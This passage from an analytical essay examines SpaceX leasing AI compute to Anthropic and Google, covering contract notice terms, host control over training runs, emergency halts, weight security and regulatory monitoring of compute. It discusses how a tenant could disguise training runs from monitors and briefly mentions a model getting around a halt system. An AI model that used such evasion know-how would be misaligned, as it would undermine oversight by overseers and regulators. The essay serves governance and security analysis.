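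According to robonomics, Musk called the Anthropic lease a short-term deal. Such a deal would fit a plan to improve SpaceX's accounts before the listing, but SpaceX expanded the lease after its shares were trading. The company still had a reason to support its share price. In July, *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described analysts pressing it to justify its valuation.

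The most direct evidence of Musk's thinking is a New York Times report, published on 23 November according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*. In August, Musk temporarily renamed a chat group of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". A German account of the report, *SpaceX-Aktie*, adds that Musk wrote in the same chat that revenue per GPU mattered in the end, not benchmark scores, and that companies that couldn't pay for their GPUs would go bankrupt or end up renting them out. Three people familiar with Musk's remarks told the Times he had said that renting to competitors was more lucrative than using the chips for SpaceX's own products.

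Musk was scolding engineers for wasting chips at the time, so the chat's name may have been partly a taunt. The messages also came three months after the first lease, so they are better evidence of why SpaceX kept renting out chips than of why it started. Still, they are consistent with what Nicolas Owens, an analyst at Morningstar, told the Times. He said SpaceX was making much more from renting than from Grok, and thought this unlikely to change while Grok was not the leading model.

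In the third quarter, SpaceX's AI division had revenue of $7.56 billion, of which a reported $5.03 billion, or two-thirds, came from Anthropic. The division brought in more than half of SpaceX's total revenue. TechRadar attributes that whole share to leasing, but the division also includes Cursor, Grok and X, and SpaceX doesn't report its rental income separately.

Renting out compute has become part of SpaceX's plans, though it may have begun as a use for spare chips. The first version of its prospectus described the Anthropic deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", as The Deep Dive noted. The June version dropped the word "unused" and described a "dual monetization strategy", in which SpaceX can rent capacity out or move it back to its own models. In November, the company announced plans to invest more than $74 billion in two new computing campuses, according to Daily Pakistan.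 It hasn't said how much of that capacity is for tenants, but an investment that large suggests it isn't renting only to get rid of a surplus.

### Meta's case for renting out some of its chips

Meta faces the same choice but hasn't yet signed a large tenant. Zuckerberg told analysts on a July call that businesses had offered to take Meta's capacity "at a meaningful premium" over what it had cost to build (Khaleej Times, *Meta's splurge on AI lays bare its compute conundrum*, 2026). He saw a big opportunity in compute sales, but expected a "significantly higher margin on selling intelligence rather than selling compute directly".

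This argument holds if demand for Meta's AI products is limited. Meta should keep the chips it can use profitably for its own products, and it can rent out the rest. But it has yet to show how many chips it can use profitably. It gave few details of how AI assistants and business agents would earn back its spending, and its chief financial officer, Susan Li, would not say whether Meta would use all its own capacity through 2027.

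Meta also needs cash. Its free cash flow, the money left after running the business and investing in it, fell by 91 per cent to $784 million in the second quarter. Rent would arrive much sooner than profits from products still in development. Yet Meta was also buying capacity from other companies. Zuckerberg said that data centres take a long time to build, so Meta has to invest before it knows its needs. It can easily be short of chips one year and have too many the next.

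### Why the tenants pay

Anthropic had planned for its business to grow tenfold in a year. Amodei told developers in May that its revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's tighter limits at peak hours could move work to quieter times but couldn't make up for a shortage that lasted all day.

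A developer that needed hundreds of thousands of chips within weeks couldn't wait for a new data centre. SpaceX cites an industry benchmark of about two years to bring a new 100-megawatt site into service. It says it started the first cluster at Colossus 1, inside an existing factory building, in 122 days and the first at Colossus 2 in 91. Advisor Perspectives' *Forget Grok. Musk's AI Edge Is Infrastructure, Not Software* (2026) reports that nearly half of the US data centres planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellation. The developer had to find a company that already owned the chips, and few companies other than its competitors did.

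Anthropic could also earn more from the chips than SpaceX could. Mirae assumed, based on Amodei's public remarks, that each dollar spent on inference brings in about three dollars of revenue. At that rate, $5 billion a year of rented inference capacity would add about $15 billion in revenue. The multiplier is a rough assumption, but paying customers were already running into Anthropic's limits, so at least some of the demand already existed. Both companies can gain from the lease because the rent can be more than the chips are worth to SpaceX and still less than they are worth to Anthropic.

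Other developers were short of chips too. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company was making "very tough trades" and not pursuing some projects because it lacked compute. Google said it wanted SpaceX's capacity because demand for Gemini Enterprise was growing rapidly.

### Rising rents and unwanted servers

Rental prices rose sharply in the spring. Feedbagel's *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%* reports that a Blackwell chip rented for $4.08 an hour, up from $2.75 two months earlier. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20 per cent and its minimum contract from one year to three. SpaceX's tenants could leave much sooner than that, which helps explain the higher prices they pay.

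The technology critic Ed Zitron argued that Meta's interest in leasing showed it had built too much. ARPU replied that rents would be falling if the market had too many chips, and in mid-2026 they were still rising. Rising rents show that the market as a whole was short of chips, but Zitron could still be right about Meta, because a single company can own more than it can use profitably, as SpaceX seems to have done in 2025.

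By late 2026 the market appeared to be splitting. According to Daily Pakistan, Musk wrote on X that rents were rising for the large groups of linked GPUs used in training but falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000. He has an interest in saying so, because SpaceX rents out large groups. But there are also signs of a surplus of smaller groups from brokers with no stake in SpaceX's prices. They said in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* that some AI start-ups had committed to more servers than they needed and were quietly trying to rent them out.

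This split makes sense because a developer can't replace a 100,000-GPU training cluster with fifty 2,000-GPU clusters in different places. It could use the smaller clusters for inference, but it would have to negotiate with each owner, check their security and connect its software to every site.

Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, once leased AI servers from Amazon and then found that few people would pay for its service. According to The Information, it discussed subletting the servers to other AI companies. A start-up in that position has reason to accept almost any rent, because otherwise it keeps paying for machines that earn nothing.

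## Who controls a training run on somebody else's machines?

A developer that trains a model in its own data centre can start the run, direct it, stop it, and keep the machines for as long as it likes. A developer that rents machines, the tenant, shares some of these powers with the host. Directing a run means choosing what the model learns from, how the software scores it and when to change the training. A tenant whose run is stopped still has the machines and can start again the same day, but if the host takes the machines back, the tenant has to find others.

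| Form of contract | Who starts the run | Who directs it | Who can stop it | Who can take the machines back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented building, tenant's own chips | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant, or the landlord by cutting power | Nobody, though the landlord may end the lease on the building |
| Leased chips | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant, or the site's operator by cutting power | Leasing company, normally only after a default |
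| Dedicated machines | Tenant, once the host grants access | Tenant | Tenant or host | Host |
| Managed cloud service | Tenant submits the job and the host's software launches it | Tenant | Tenant or host | Host |
| Reserved capacity from a reseller | Tenant, once the reseller arranges access | Tenant | Tenant or original host, and often the reseller | Original host or reseller |

The tenant directs the run under every form of contract, because directing it takes the training code and people who understand it. A managed service chooses which machines a job uses, and a host can decide whether a run continues, but neither decides what the model learns. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud AI, told Fortune that whoever controls the data centre controls how AI is applied (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*), but that claim is too strong for training.

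### What the host can and can't do

A host can cut off a tenant in several ways, but not all of them stop a training run. If the host revokes the tenant's accounts, the tenant's engineers lose access, but a job that is already running may continue unsupervised. A job can also continue after the host cuts the cluster's external network connection, if the training data is stored on site. Cutting the network between the chips stalls the job within seconds, because every chip waits for the others at each step. Cutting the power stops everything, including any models serving customers from the same building.

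The host can also remove individual machines and give them to someone else. A large job usually crashes when it loses a machine, and then has to restart from its last save with a spare machine replacing the lost one.

Without the tenant's software and keys, the host can't resume the run for itself or sensibly change the training data or scoring. If the tenant encrypts its saved files and keeps the keys elsewhere, the host can delete those files but not use them. (Whether it could copy the weights from a running chip is a separate security problem.) A host that takes back its cluster therefore gets the chips but not the half-trained model. The chips alone are worth taking back for a host like SpaceX, which can train Grok on them.

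A host can slow a tenant down without ending the lease by repairing its own machines first, delivering the newest machines late, or keeping scarce power for itself. This is a bigger worry at Colossus 2, where SpaceX has trained Grok 5, than at Colossus 1, which Anthropic has to itself. In its May prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX described giving customers access only to "select compute capacity" alongside its own work. Even if Anthropic has sole use of its chips during the lease, the two companies presumably depend on the same power supply and repair staff.

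Cape Fear Advisors pointed out in July that SpaceX might also favour one tenant over another. If SpaceX couldn't build Google's capacity by the September deadline, it could serve Google from machines already leased to Anthropic. There is no sign that it did so. Google could also have left the deal if the chips were more than a month late.

So far, SpaceX seems to have put its tenants ahead of at least some of its own work. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk has sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine, an image generator, while SpaceX rents to the two companies. That could change quickly if Grok began to earn more than the rent.

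### How much notice SpaceX has to give

The four public accounts of when SpaceX or Anthropic may end the lease contradict each other. Except in the last row, the dates in the table are counted from 3 May 2026, when the companies signed the first agreements.

| Account | Terms | Earliest end |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's first public prospectus, 20 May | 90 days' notice, with no initial period mentioned | 1 August 2026 |
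| Musk on X, 28 May | 180-day lease, with 90 days' notice "thereafter" | 30 October 2026 or 28 January 2027 |
| SpaceX's final prospectus, 12 June | 90 days' notice after the first three months | 1 November 2026 |
| Anthropic's prospectus, 26 October | 90 days' notice after fixed periods ending in January and March 2027 | April 2027 for one agreement, end of May 2027 for the other |

Musk's wording allows two possible end dates. If the 180 days include the notice period, his account matches the June prospectus almost to the day. If notice could only begin after day 180, Anthropic had three more months. The first reading is more likely, since SpaceX put the June terms in a legal filing two weeks later.

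Musk also wrote that the lease's short term "was our request, not Anthropic's", in a post quoted in The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. He promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp", but said SpaceX "might need it back at some point" if compute became very tight. He added that the lease might still last for years, according to The Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic*.

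The October terms give Anthropic more security than it had in June. Cape Fear Advisors noted that the 90-day clause survived and that the first date for giving notice moved from August to January. There are now at least two agreements, one fixed until January and one until March. Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX has said how the machines are divided between the agreements, so outsiders can't tell how much capacity SpaceX could withdraw first. Anthropic gave only the months in which the fixed periods end, so the exact dates are uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) assumes notice on the last day of each month, which would end the agreements at the end of April and the end of June.

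In November an X account posted what it called a summary of an Anthropic meeting with analysts. According to the post, Anthropic said that its SpaceX contract would not run past the middle of 2027. Neither company confirmed this. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite, and Infobae found no report of a cancellation notice. The rumour is consistent with the contract, since both agreements could first have ended in mid-2027.

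Anthropic's contracts with its other large suppliers bind it much more firmly. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which carries a Reuters report on an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus, describes the Microsoft commitment as non-cancellable unless Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Neither side can cancel the Broadcom chip leases except after a default. Google and Amazon have take-or-pay terms. But these clauses mostly describe what Anthropic owes. Its promise to pay Google for seven years doesn't show when Google may suspend service. Anthropic warned investors of the harm if suppliers "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" its compute.

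The most likely use of a notice clause may be to renegotiate the price. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued on a podcast in November that SpaceX could give notice during a shortage and offer the same machines back at two or three times the price. Musk answered that the clause "works both ways", because SpaceX would lose revenue if compute became cheap, according to Teslarati's *SpaceX's Anthropic deal has a catch, and Elon Musk just addressed it*. He is right about the contract, and in a glut SpaceX would have to find a new tenant, but the two sides don't face equal delays. Musk himself says that SpaceX needs eight or nine months to bring a data centre online and its competitors need two and a half years. Ninety days' notice is too short to build a replacement, so in a tight market Anthropic would have to find spare capacity elsewhere or pay the higher price.

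### Why the contracts aren't public

The full agreements would settle most of these questions. US securities rules require a company to file its important contracts but exempt those made in the ordinary course of business. The exemption has four exceptions, including one for contracts on which the business is "substantially dependent". SpaceX relied on the exemption when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked about the Anthropic contracts, the day after Musk's posts.

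According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX's lawyers gave two reasons in their 1 June reply why the exception didn't apply. First, if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", or SpaceX could use it for its own models. Second, either party could leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences", which SpaceX called inconsistent with substantial dependence. SpaceX said it had negotiated the termination clause partly for this flexibility.

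The first argument was plausible, given how short of chips other developers were, but the second is weaker. A tenant's right to leave makes the rent less secure, but a company can still depend heavily on it. Cape Fear Advisors compared the $15 billion a year that Anthropic had agreed to pay with SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion, and concluded that SpaceX did depend on the contract. The October terms weaken the second argument further, because for several months neither side can give notice.

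The SEC published the correspondence on 13 July, 31 days after the shares began trading, according to The National Law Review's *The SEC's Review of SpaceX*. The first public investors therefore bought without seeing SpaceX's reasons for withholding the contracts. They also couldn't check whether the contracts gave SpaceX a faster way to take the machines back.

### Musk's right to "reclaim the compute"

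When Anthropic announced the lease in May, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions ...". Roytburg noted that the announcement didn't mention this right and that it was unclear whether the contract did. According to The Indian Express, the warning also applied to SpaceX's other cloud customers. NDTV's *Musk Once Slammed Anthropic As A Threat to Civilisation* (2026) described the post's claim as an alleged "Humanity Clause" but cited no document.

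The right may be in the contract, or Musk may have been describing what he would do. "Reserves the right" sounds like contract language, but the published accounts of the terms in both companies' prospectuses mention only the notice periods, and Musk mentioned only those when he explained the lease three weeks later. These are short summaries, so the omission proves little.

Once the fixed periods end, SpaceX can get its machines back by giving 90 days' notice for any reason. A special clause letting it reclaim them would matter during the fixed periods, or if SpaceX wanted to act within hours.

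Letting the host stop a training run has some advantages. The host physically controls the machines, so it can act in minutes without waiting for a court or a regulator. It doesn't need the agreement of the tenant's managers, who may be reluctant to abandon a run that has already cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It could also stop the run if the tenant's own controls had failed. A host that competes with the tenant may notice a problem sooner than a neutral host would, because it understands the technology and has no wish to excuse its rival.

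But "actions that harm humanity" is not a usable standard. Less than three months before the lease, Musk called Claude "misanthropic and evil" because he thought it was biased against whites, Asians, heterosexuals and men, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports. Many people who worry about dangerous AI would not consider a chatbot's alleged bias a reason to seize a cluster, and we can't tell from Musk's post whether he would.

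As far as anyone outside the companies knows, Musk would make the decision about a competitor himself, with no neutral judge. Gene Munster, an investor at Deepwater Asset Management, put the chance of the deal surviving two years at 80 per cent and told Fortune that the risk lay less in the provision than in who was running it. In July Musk wrote that he would "never cut them off in a way that hurt them badly", according to the Star-Telegram. The statement suggests what he intended at the time, but it is not binding.

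SpaceX has business reasons both to shut Anthropic out and to keep it as a customer. Shutting it out would weaken a rival and free up chips for Grok. But SpaceX would also lose its largest customer, so it might ignore a real danger to keep the rent. Shutting Anthropic out also might not prevent the harm, because Anthropic could run the same model at Amazon or Google the next day if it had the capacity. A host's power to shut a customer out works best against a dangerous training run that can't easily move, and much less well against a finished model with copies in several places.

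Ordinary cloud contracts also let the provider suspend a customer, but on narrower grounds. Amazon's standard terms let it do so immediately if the customer's use threatens the security of Amazon's systems, exposes Amazon to legal liability or may be fraudulent. Google's standard terms give a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable-use policy, which bans activities such as spreading malware, before Google may suspend the service, though it can act at once in emergencies. Suspension is meant to last until the customer fixes the problem, so the customer doesn't automatically lose access permanently. Developers that rent whole clusters negotiate their own terms, which may differ.

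These clauses still leave the host a lot of discretion. In January 2021 Amazon suspended the social network Parler over violent posts, with about a day's notice. Parler sued, but a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service while the case continued. Parler was offline for about a month. Amazon had to point to a written policy, and Parler got a hearing before a judge, but the hearing came after Amazon had cut off its service. A tenant halfway through a training run would probably also lose the machines before getting a hearing.

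### When notice arrives halfway through a run

Suppose a tenant plans a run of 180 days and the host gives 90 days' notice on day 90. The lease then ends on the day the run is due to finish. For a run that is on schedule:

days of work left when the lease ends = planned length − day of notice − notice period

If the notice comes on day 30 instead, 60 days of work are left. With 90 days' notice, a 180-day run can be cut short only if the notice comes in its first half, and a run of 90 days or less can't be cut short at all.

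Large runs rarely stay exactly on schedule. Suppose hardware failures have put this one ten days behind when the notice arrives on day 90. The tenant could finish early and accept a slightly weaker model. Training software usually makes smaller and smaller changes to the weights towards the end, and the tenant has time to bring that phase forward. Or it could do the last ten days of work somewhere else.

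To move, the tenant needs a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights and the other numbers the software needs to resume training. At roughly 14 bytes per weight, a checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights is 14 terabytes. A link carrying 100 gigabits a second can copy that in about 19 minutes. The training data may take longer, especially if it includes video. Ten petabytes would take more than nine days on the same link, which is well within the 90 days the tenant has.

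The new chips are the harder part. If they are the same type as the old ones, engineers have to spread the checkpoint over a different number of machines and check that training continues normally. If they are a different type, the weights still work, but the tenant needs different software for arithmetic and communication, and small differences in rounding can disrupt the run. Anthropic already spreads its work over chips from four designers, including AMD, according to Tom's Hardware, so it is probably better prepared than most. But moving a huge, half-finished job is harder than choosing where to start a new one.

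If the tenant tests the new cluster before the old lease ends, it can avoid losing time on the move itself. But if the new cluster is half as fast, the last 10 days of work take 20 days, and the run finishes on day 200 instead of day 190.

A sudden cut-off is far worse. Suppose the host shuts the tenant out without notice on day 90 of a 180-day run that is on schedule. If the tenant saves a checkpoint every hour, it loses at most an hour of work, worth $265,000 on a cluster of 100,000 H100s at $2.65 an hour each. But it still has 90 days of work left and no machines to run it on. If it takes 30 days to free and test other machines, and those are half as fast, the run finishes on day 300, four months late.

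All of this assumes the tenant keeps a recent checkpoint somewhere else. If the only copies are on the host's storage, a tenant cut off on day 90 could lose the whole run so far, or about $572 million of chip time at the same price. Copying a checkpoint to another site every day protects against this loss at little cost.

Anthropic's actual terms leave a gap of this kind. If it started a six-month run at Colossus on 1 December 2026, the run would finish around 1 June 2027. Under the agreement whose fixed period ends in January, SpaceX could take the machines back between the start of April and the start of May, one to two months before the run was due to finish. Under the other agreement, the run would either finish or be cut off within a couple of days of finishing. Moore expected Anthropic to have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead, and it would be reckless not to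 have them under these terms.

### Stopping a run in an emergency

Notice periods are useless in an emergency. If a model starts to do something dangerous during training, someone has to stop it within seconds or minutes, and the tenant is usually best placed to do it. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

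The model's output is the right thing to stop first. In the later stages of training, a model often learns by carrying out tasks, such as writing and running programs, while software scores the results. Any harm it does at that stage comes through its output. Halting the output stops the model from acting, even if the chips stay on.

The tenant can halt one job this way and leave the rest of the cluster running. It keeps its machines and checkpoints, so it can investigate and then resume. A host that cuts the power stops every job on those machines, and it may not know which job is causing the trouble. A halt sets the tenant back much less than losing the cluster would, so the tenant should be more willing to use it.

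The 35 seconds, however, don't include the time it takes somebody to notice the problem and decide to give the order. A tenant's system also doesn't help if the tenant doesn't want to stop, or if the model has found a way around it. In those cases the host's switch is valuable because it doesn't depend on the tenant's software.

The two could work together, with the host as a backup the tenant can call on. This would require a phone line that somebody always answers, a way to verify the caller, and an agreed list of what to switch off. The published summaries of Anthropic's lease from SpaceX cover fees and notice but mention no such procedure. If there isn't one, a technician in Memphis who got that call would have to decide alone whether to believe it and whether to cut power to a 300-megawatt cluster.

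## What can the host learn, and are the tenant's models safe there?

In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business and its need for compute. It also warned, as Forlini quotes, that this insight "could inform their competitive strategies". Hosts gain much of it from the records they have to keep to bill tenants and repair machines, without opening any of the tenants' files. Stealing a tenant's model would do far more damage, but it would be much harder and almost certainly illegal.

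### What the host's records give away

Heim and colleagues interviewed six hosts and read the privacy policies of several more to find out what they collect. Every host knows which chips a customer rents and for how many hours. Hosts also measure power and the traffic between machines, and some record how heavily each chip is used. By design, they don't usually keep or inspect a tenant's code, data or training settings.

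| What the host records | What a rival could infer |
|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, and hours of use | The largest training run the tenant could have done, and a rough range for the model's size |
| Power | When a long run starts and ends, or how fast customer demand is growing |
| Traffic between machines and to storage | The pace of training and the size of the saved model |
| Faults, repairs and restarts | How many chips one job uses and how much time the tenant loses to failures |
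| Times of log-ins and support requests | When the tenant's engineers are preparing or rescuing something big |
| New orders and delivery dates | How fast the tenant expects to grow and when it could start a larger run |

Suppose a host sees a tenant keep 100,000 H100s at high power for 29 days. If the chips achieved 30 to 50 per cent of their peak speed, the run took between 7.5 × 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP. A rival could then estimate the size of the model with a common approximation:

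training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that make up the training data. At 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that DeepMind researchers recommended in 2022, a run of 10^26 FLOP produces a model with about 900 billion weights. At 100 tokens per weight, the model has about 400 billion. Developers often prefer the smaller model because it costs less to run. Many models also use only some of their weights for each token, and the formula counts only those, so the full model could be several times larger. A rival can therefore get only a vague idea of the model's size from chip-hours alone.

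Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, can help the host estimate the model's size. A tenant that regularly writes 14-terabyte checkpoints to the host's storage is probably training a model with about a trillion weights. Encryption hides a file's contents but not its size. The tenant can hide the size by adding meaningless data or by using storage that the host doesn't run.

The end of a run may be the most valuable thing for a competitor to know. Developers usually spend weeks or months on further training and testing before they release a model, so a host that noticed the change in power use could bring its own release forward. In experiments, software can pick out training from such signals, though mostly on much smaller systems. The host might still misread the change, because the run could have failed or the tenant could have switched the cluster to inference. The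 host also can't tell from the records how good the model is.

A tenant's orders for compute are easier for the host to interpret. SpaceX knew about each increase in Anthropic's lease before investors did, while it was also deciding how much compute to give Grok. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can also see part of the demand for Claude, because they sell access to it through their own cloud platforms.

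A tenant can limit what each host learns by spreading its work across several hosts. SpaceX will receive at most about 15 per cent of the money in the deals named in Anthropic's prospectus. But those deals run for many years, and SpaceX's share is much larger now. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, or about $1.9 billion a month. At full delivery, it will pay SpaceX alone $3.1 billion a month.

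The lease gives Anthropic some legal protection. According to SpaceX's prospectus, as reported by Tesla Mag, a French magazine for Tesla owners, Anthropic keeps ownership of its content, models and related data. This would help Anthropic in court if SpaceX copied a model. Anthropic's ownership probably doesn't extend to records SpaceX makes for itself, such as power readings and repair logs. The full contract may restrict who at SpaceX can see those records, but the published summaries mention no such rule. Tesla Mag asked Anthropic on 24 November what guarantees protect its models and its customers' data at a competitor's site, and had received no answer when it published.

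### Where the weights are and who can reach them

No single chip holds the whole model during a large training run. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the software has to divide the 14 terabytes needed to train a trillion-weight model among at least 175 chips. The complete model exists in one place only when the software saves a checkpoint.

A finished model takes up less space than one still in training. At two bytes per weight, a trillion weights fit in the memory of 25 H100s, or in a single rack of newer chips. A finished model is also worth more to a thief, so serving customers from a competitor's site may be riskier than training there. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic is using Colossus 1 for inference. If so, finished Claude models are running on SpaceX's machines.

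The host's guards, technicians and contractors can physically reach those machines. On many cloud services, its administrators also control the hypervisor, the software that divides one server into several virtual ones. Heim and colleagues think a careful tenant with a careful host is well protected against most opportunistic attackers, but that the usual measures are almost certainly inadequate against expert state-backed hackers.

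Anthropic's prospectus lists such hackers and the company's own staff as risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* mentions employees under outside pressure and impostors hired under false identities. When Anthropic rents compute, it also has to worry about the host's employees, whom it doesn't choose.

SpaceX as a company has good reasons not to steal Claude. It could lose its largest customer, face an enormous lawsuit and drive away its other tenants. Those reasons matter much less to a SpaceX employee acting alone, or to a spy working there.

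### What the tenant can do about it

Dedicated machines keep other customers away from the tenant's work, and encryption protects stored checkpoints and data moving between sites if only the tenant holds the keys. But the chips compute on unencrypted numbers, so the weights are exposed inside the host's machines while the chips are running.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by using chip features to keep data encrypted or isolated while it is being processed, so that even the machine's operator can't read it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design for running Claude this way, which the company developed with the security firm Pattern Labs.

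The weights arrive at the server encrypted. As the server starts, a security chip measures each piece of software and produces a hash, a short code that changes if the software does. A separate key server releases the decryption key only if the hash matches the expected one. A small program called the loader then decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chip. The loader accepts only code that Anthropic's own system has signed, which means several engineers have reviewed it. Even if an attacker controls the rest of the server's software, the weights should stay inside the loader and the AI chip.

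In June 2025 this design still depended on trusting the host. Not all AI chips fully supported confidential computing, and the methods for sharing encrypted memory between a server and its AI chips were not well established. Anthropic wrote that it would meanwhile rely on its compute providers for the security of the data centre and the hypervisor. That may be enough against an outside hacker, but it leaves a gap if the host itself wants the weights. Anthropic also described the work as early research, so it is unclear how much of the design it has used at Colossus or elsewhere.

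### Why training is harder to protect

Inference needs this protection on only one machine or a few, but training needs it on thousands of machines at once and on the links between them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest encrypting those links, which could protect both the weights and the training data. They note that engineers still need better ways to protect chips from physical tampering by well-resourced attackers, and that any solution has to work with many chip designs and network layouts.

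Chipmakers have made progress since then. Nvidia first built confidential computing into a GPU with the H100, and in January 2026 it announced that its Vera Rubin system would extend the protection across a rack of 72 GPUs. One rack is enough to run most models, but 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,400 racks, and the traffic between them would also need protection. Colossus 1 consists mostly of H100s and H200s, which are two generations older than Vera Rubin.

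Training code is also a problem because researchers change it constantly. Requiring several engineers to review every program before it runs would slow them down much more than it slows a team serving a finished model. Anthropic uses chips from four designers, so it would also need a secure version of its software for each.

A dishonest host could alter a model instead of copying it. The tenant can detect changes to saved files by recording a hash of each checkpoint and checking it before training resumes. It can also repeat a sample of the training steps on other machines and compare the results. A small change made during computation would be harder to catch, because ordinary hardware faults also produce wrong numbers.

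### What developers have promised

RAND, an American research organisation, defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). A developer at SL1 can stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. SL3 covers organised criminals and insiders. SL4 covers most operations by the world's leading hacking organisations, and SL5 covers the operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority. RAND also advised developers to keep the weights on a small number of closely watched systems, which is difficult for a company that serves its models from many hosts' data centres.

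Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's security levels. The September 2025 version recommended SL2 for most of the dangerous capabilities it covered, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. Google now rents from SpaceX too, so if it runs Gemini there, Gemini's security depends partly on SpaceX's.

Anthropic has its own scale. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures it introduced with Claude Opus 4, partly to protect the weights. In the policy behind these measures, Anthropic promised strong protection against criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, "corporate espionage teams" and some state programmes. This is close to SL3 against outsiders but weaker against insiders. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, access to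 systems that process the weights.

The policy didn't make clear whether a host's staff counted as insiders. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that they did not. He reasoned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could all have corporate espionage teams, and that Anthropic had promised to keep such teams out. Yet Claude ran in these companies' ordinary data centres. With a senior executive's approval, he argued, such a team could get physical access to the machines, and Anthropic probably had no cameras or reliable access logs of its own to detect it.

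Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections at every site, including its cloud providers'. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said that the May change had put the scenario outside the policy's scope. He doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that their executives would approve a theft. Habryka also thought a theft unlikely. He guessed that there was about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three had a capable team, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would think an attempt worthwhile within a year.

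They also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covered. Habryka had assumed 50 to 100 people, all working for Anthropic, and calculated that including the hosts' staff would raise the number to 2,000 or 3,000. Karnofsky didn't believe that thousands of people at the hosts had authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that the policy referred to access to the machines, which many more people have. His reading fits the policy better, since its definition refers to systems that process weights.

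On either reading, Anthropic's promise covered outside attackers at rented sites. The dispute was over whether it also covered the host's own people. As Anthropic read the policy, it gave no assurance against executives who could arrange their own access. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, is organised around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with the old safety levels in an appendix. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report includes a short section on the security of its weights. A developer whose promise excludes insiders still needs to state whether those insiders include the host's staff. That question matters more now that Anthropic rents from SpaceX, which has been a cloud provider for only a few months.

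### Secrecy from a rival, secrecy from a regulator

The host's records are also useful for overseeing AI development. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates billing and usage records as the monitoring tool regulators could use most readily, because hosts already collect them. Some proposals would require hosts to report very large training runs. But if a tenant hides its work from a competing host, the host has less to report.

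Encrypting a tenant's code and data takes little away from a regulator, because hosts don't normally inspect them. Billing records still show the chip-hours used, and Heim and colleagues consider these records very difficult or impossible for a customer to falsify. Confidential computing may leave the host with fewer readings from individual chips, because secure designs switch off debugging features, but it doesn't hide how much power the building uses.

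Disguising the pattern of work is much worse for oversight. A tenant could give its chips pointless calculations to do, so that power use stayed level when a run ended. This would make it harder for SpaceX to time a Grok release against Claude's, but also harder for it to tell a regulator that a large run had taken place. Few tenants are likely to do this, because it is expensive. Giving up 5 per cent of a cluster of 100,000 H100s would cost about $318,000 a day at $2.65 per chip-hour.

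The tenant could instead report directly to the regulator. This keeps the tenant's plans from the host, which is a rival, but the regulator then has to trust what the tenant reports. Ansari notes that the EU, the UK and the US have all relied on figures from developers and have no independent technical way to check them.

Chips could eventually provide that check. O'Gara and colleagues describe hardware that would report a few facts about a job, such as how much compute it used, without revealing the code, data or weights. The chip would sign the report with a secret key, and the regulator would use a matching public key to confirm that nobody had altered it. If the chip also encrypted the report for the regulator, the host could pass it on without being able to read it.

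Secure meters are years away. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, but its designers meant them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. He cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough to be useful. Even if work had begun when he published in April 2026, regulators could not rely on them before late 2031.

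Until then, a host could let only its data-centre staff see a tenant's usage records. Those staff could report to the regulator without telling the people who build the host's models, and an outside auditor could check who had opened the records. This separation would be hard to arrange at SpaceX, where Musk oversees both the leasing business and Grok.

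## Can an outsider tell that a rented cluster is training a large model?

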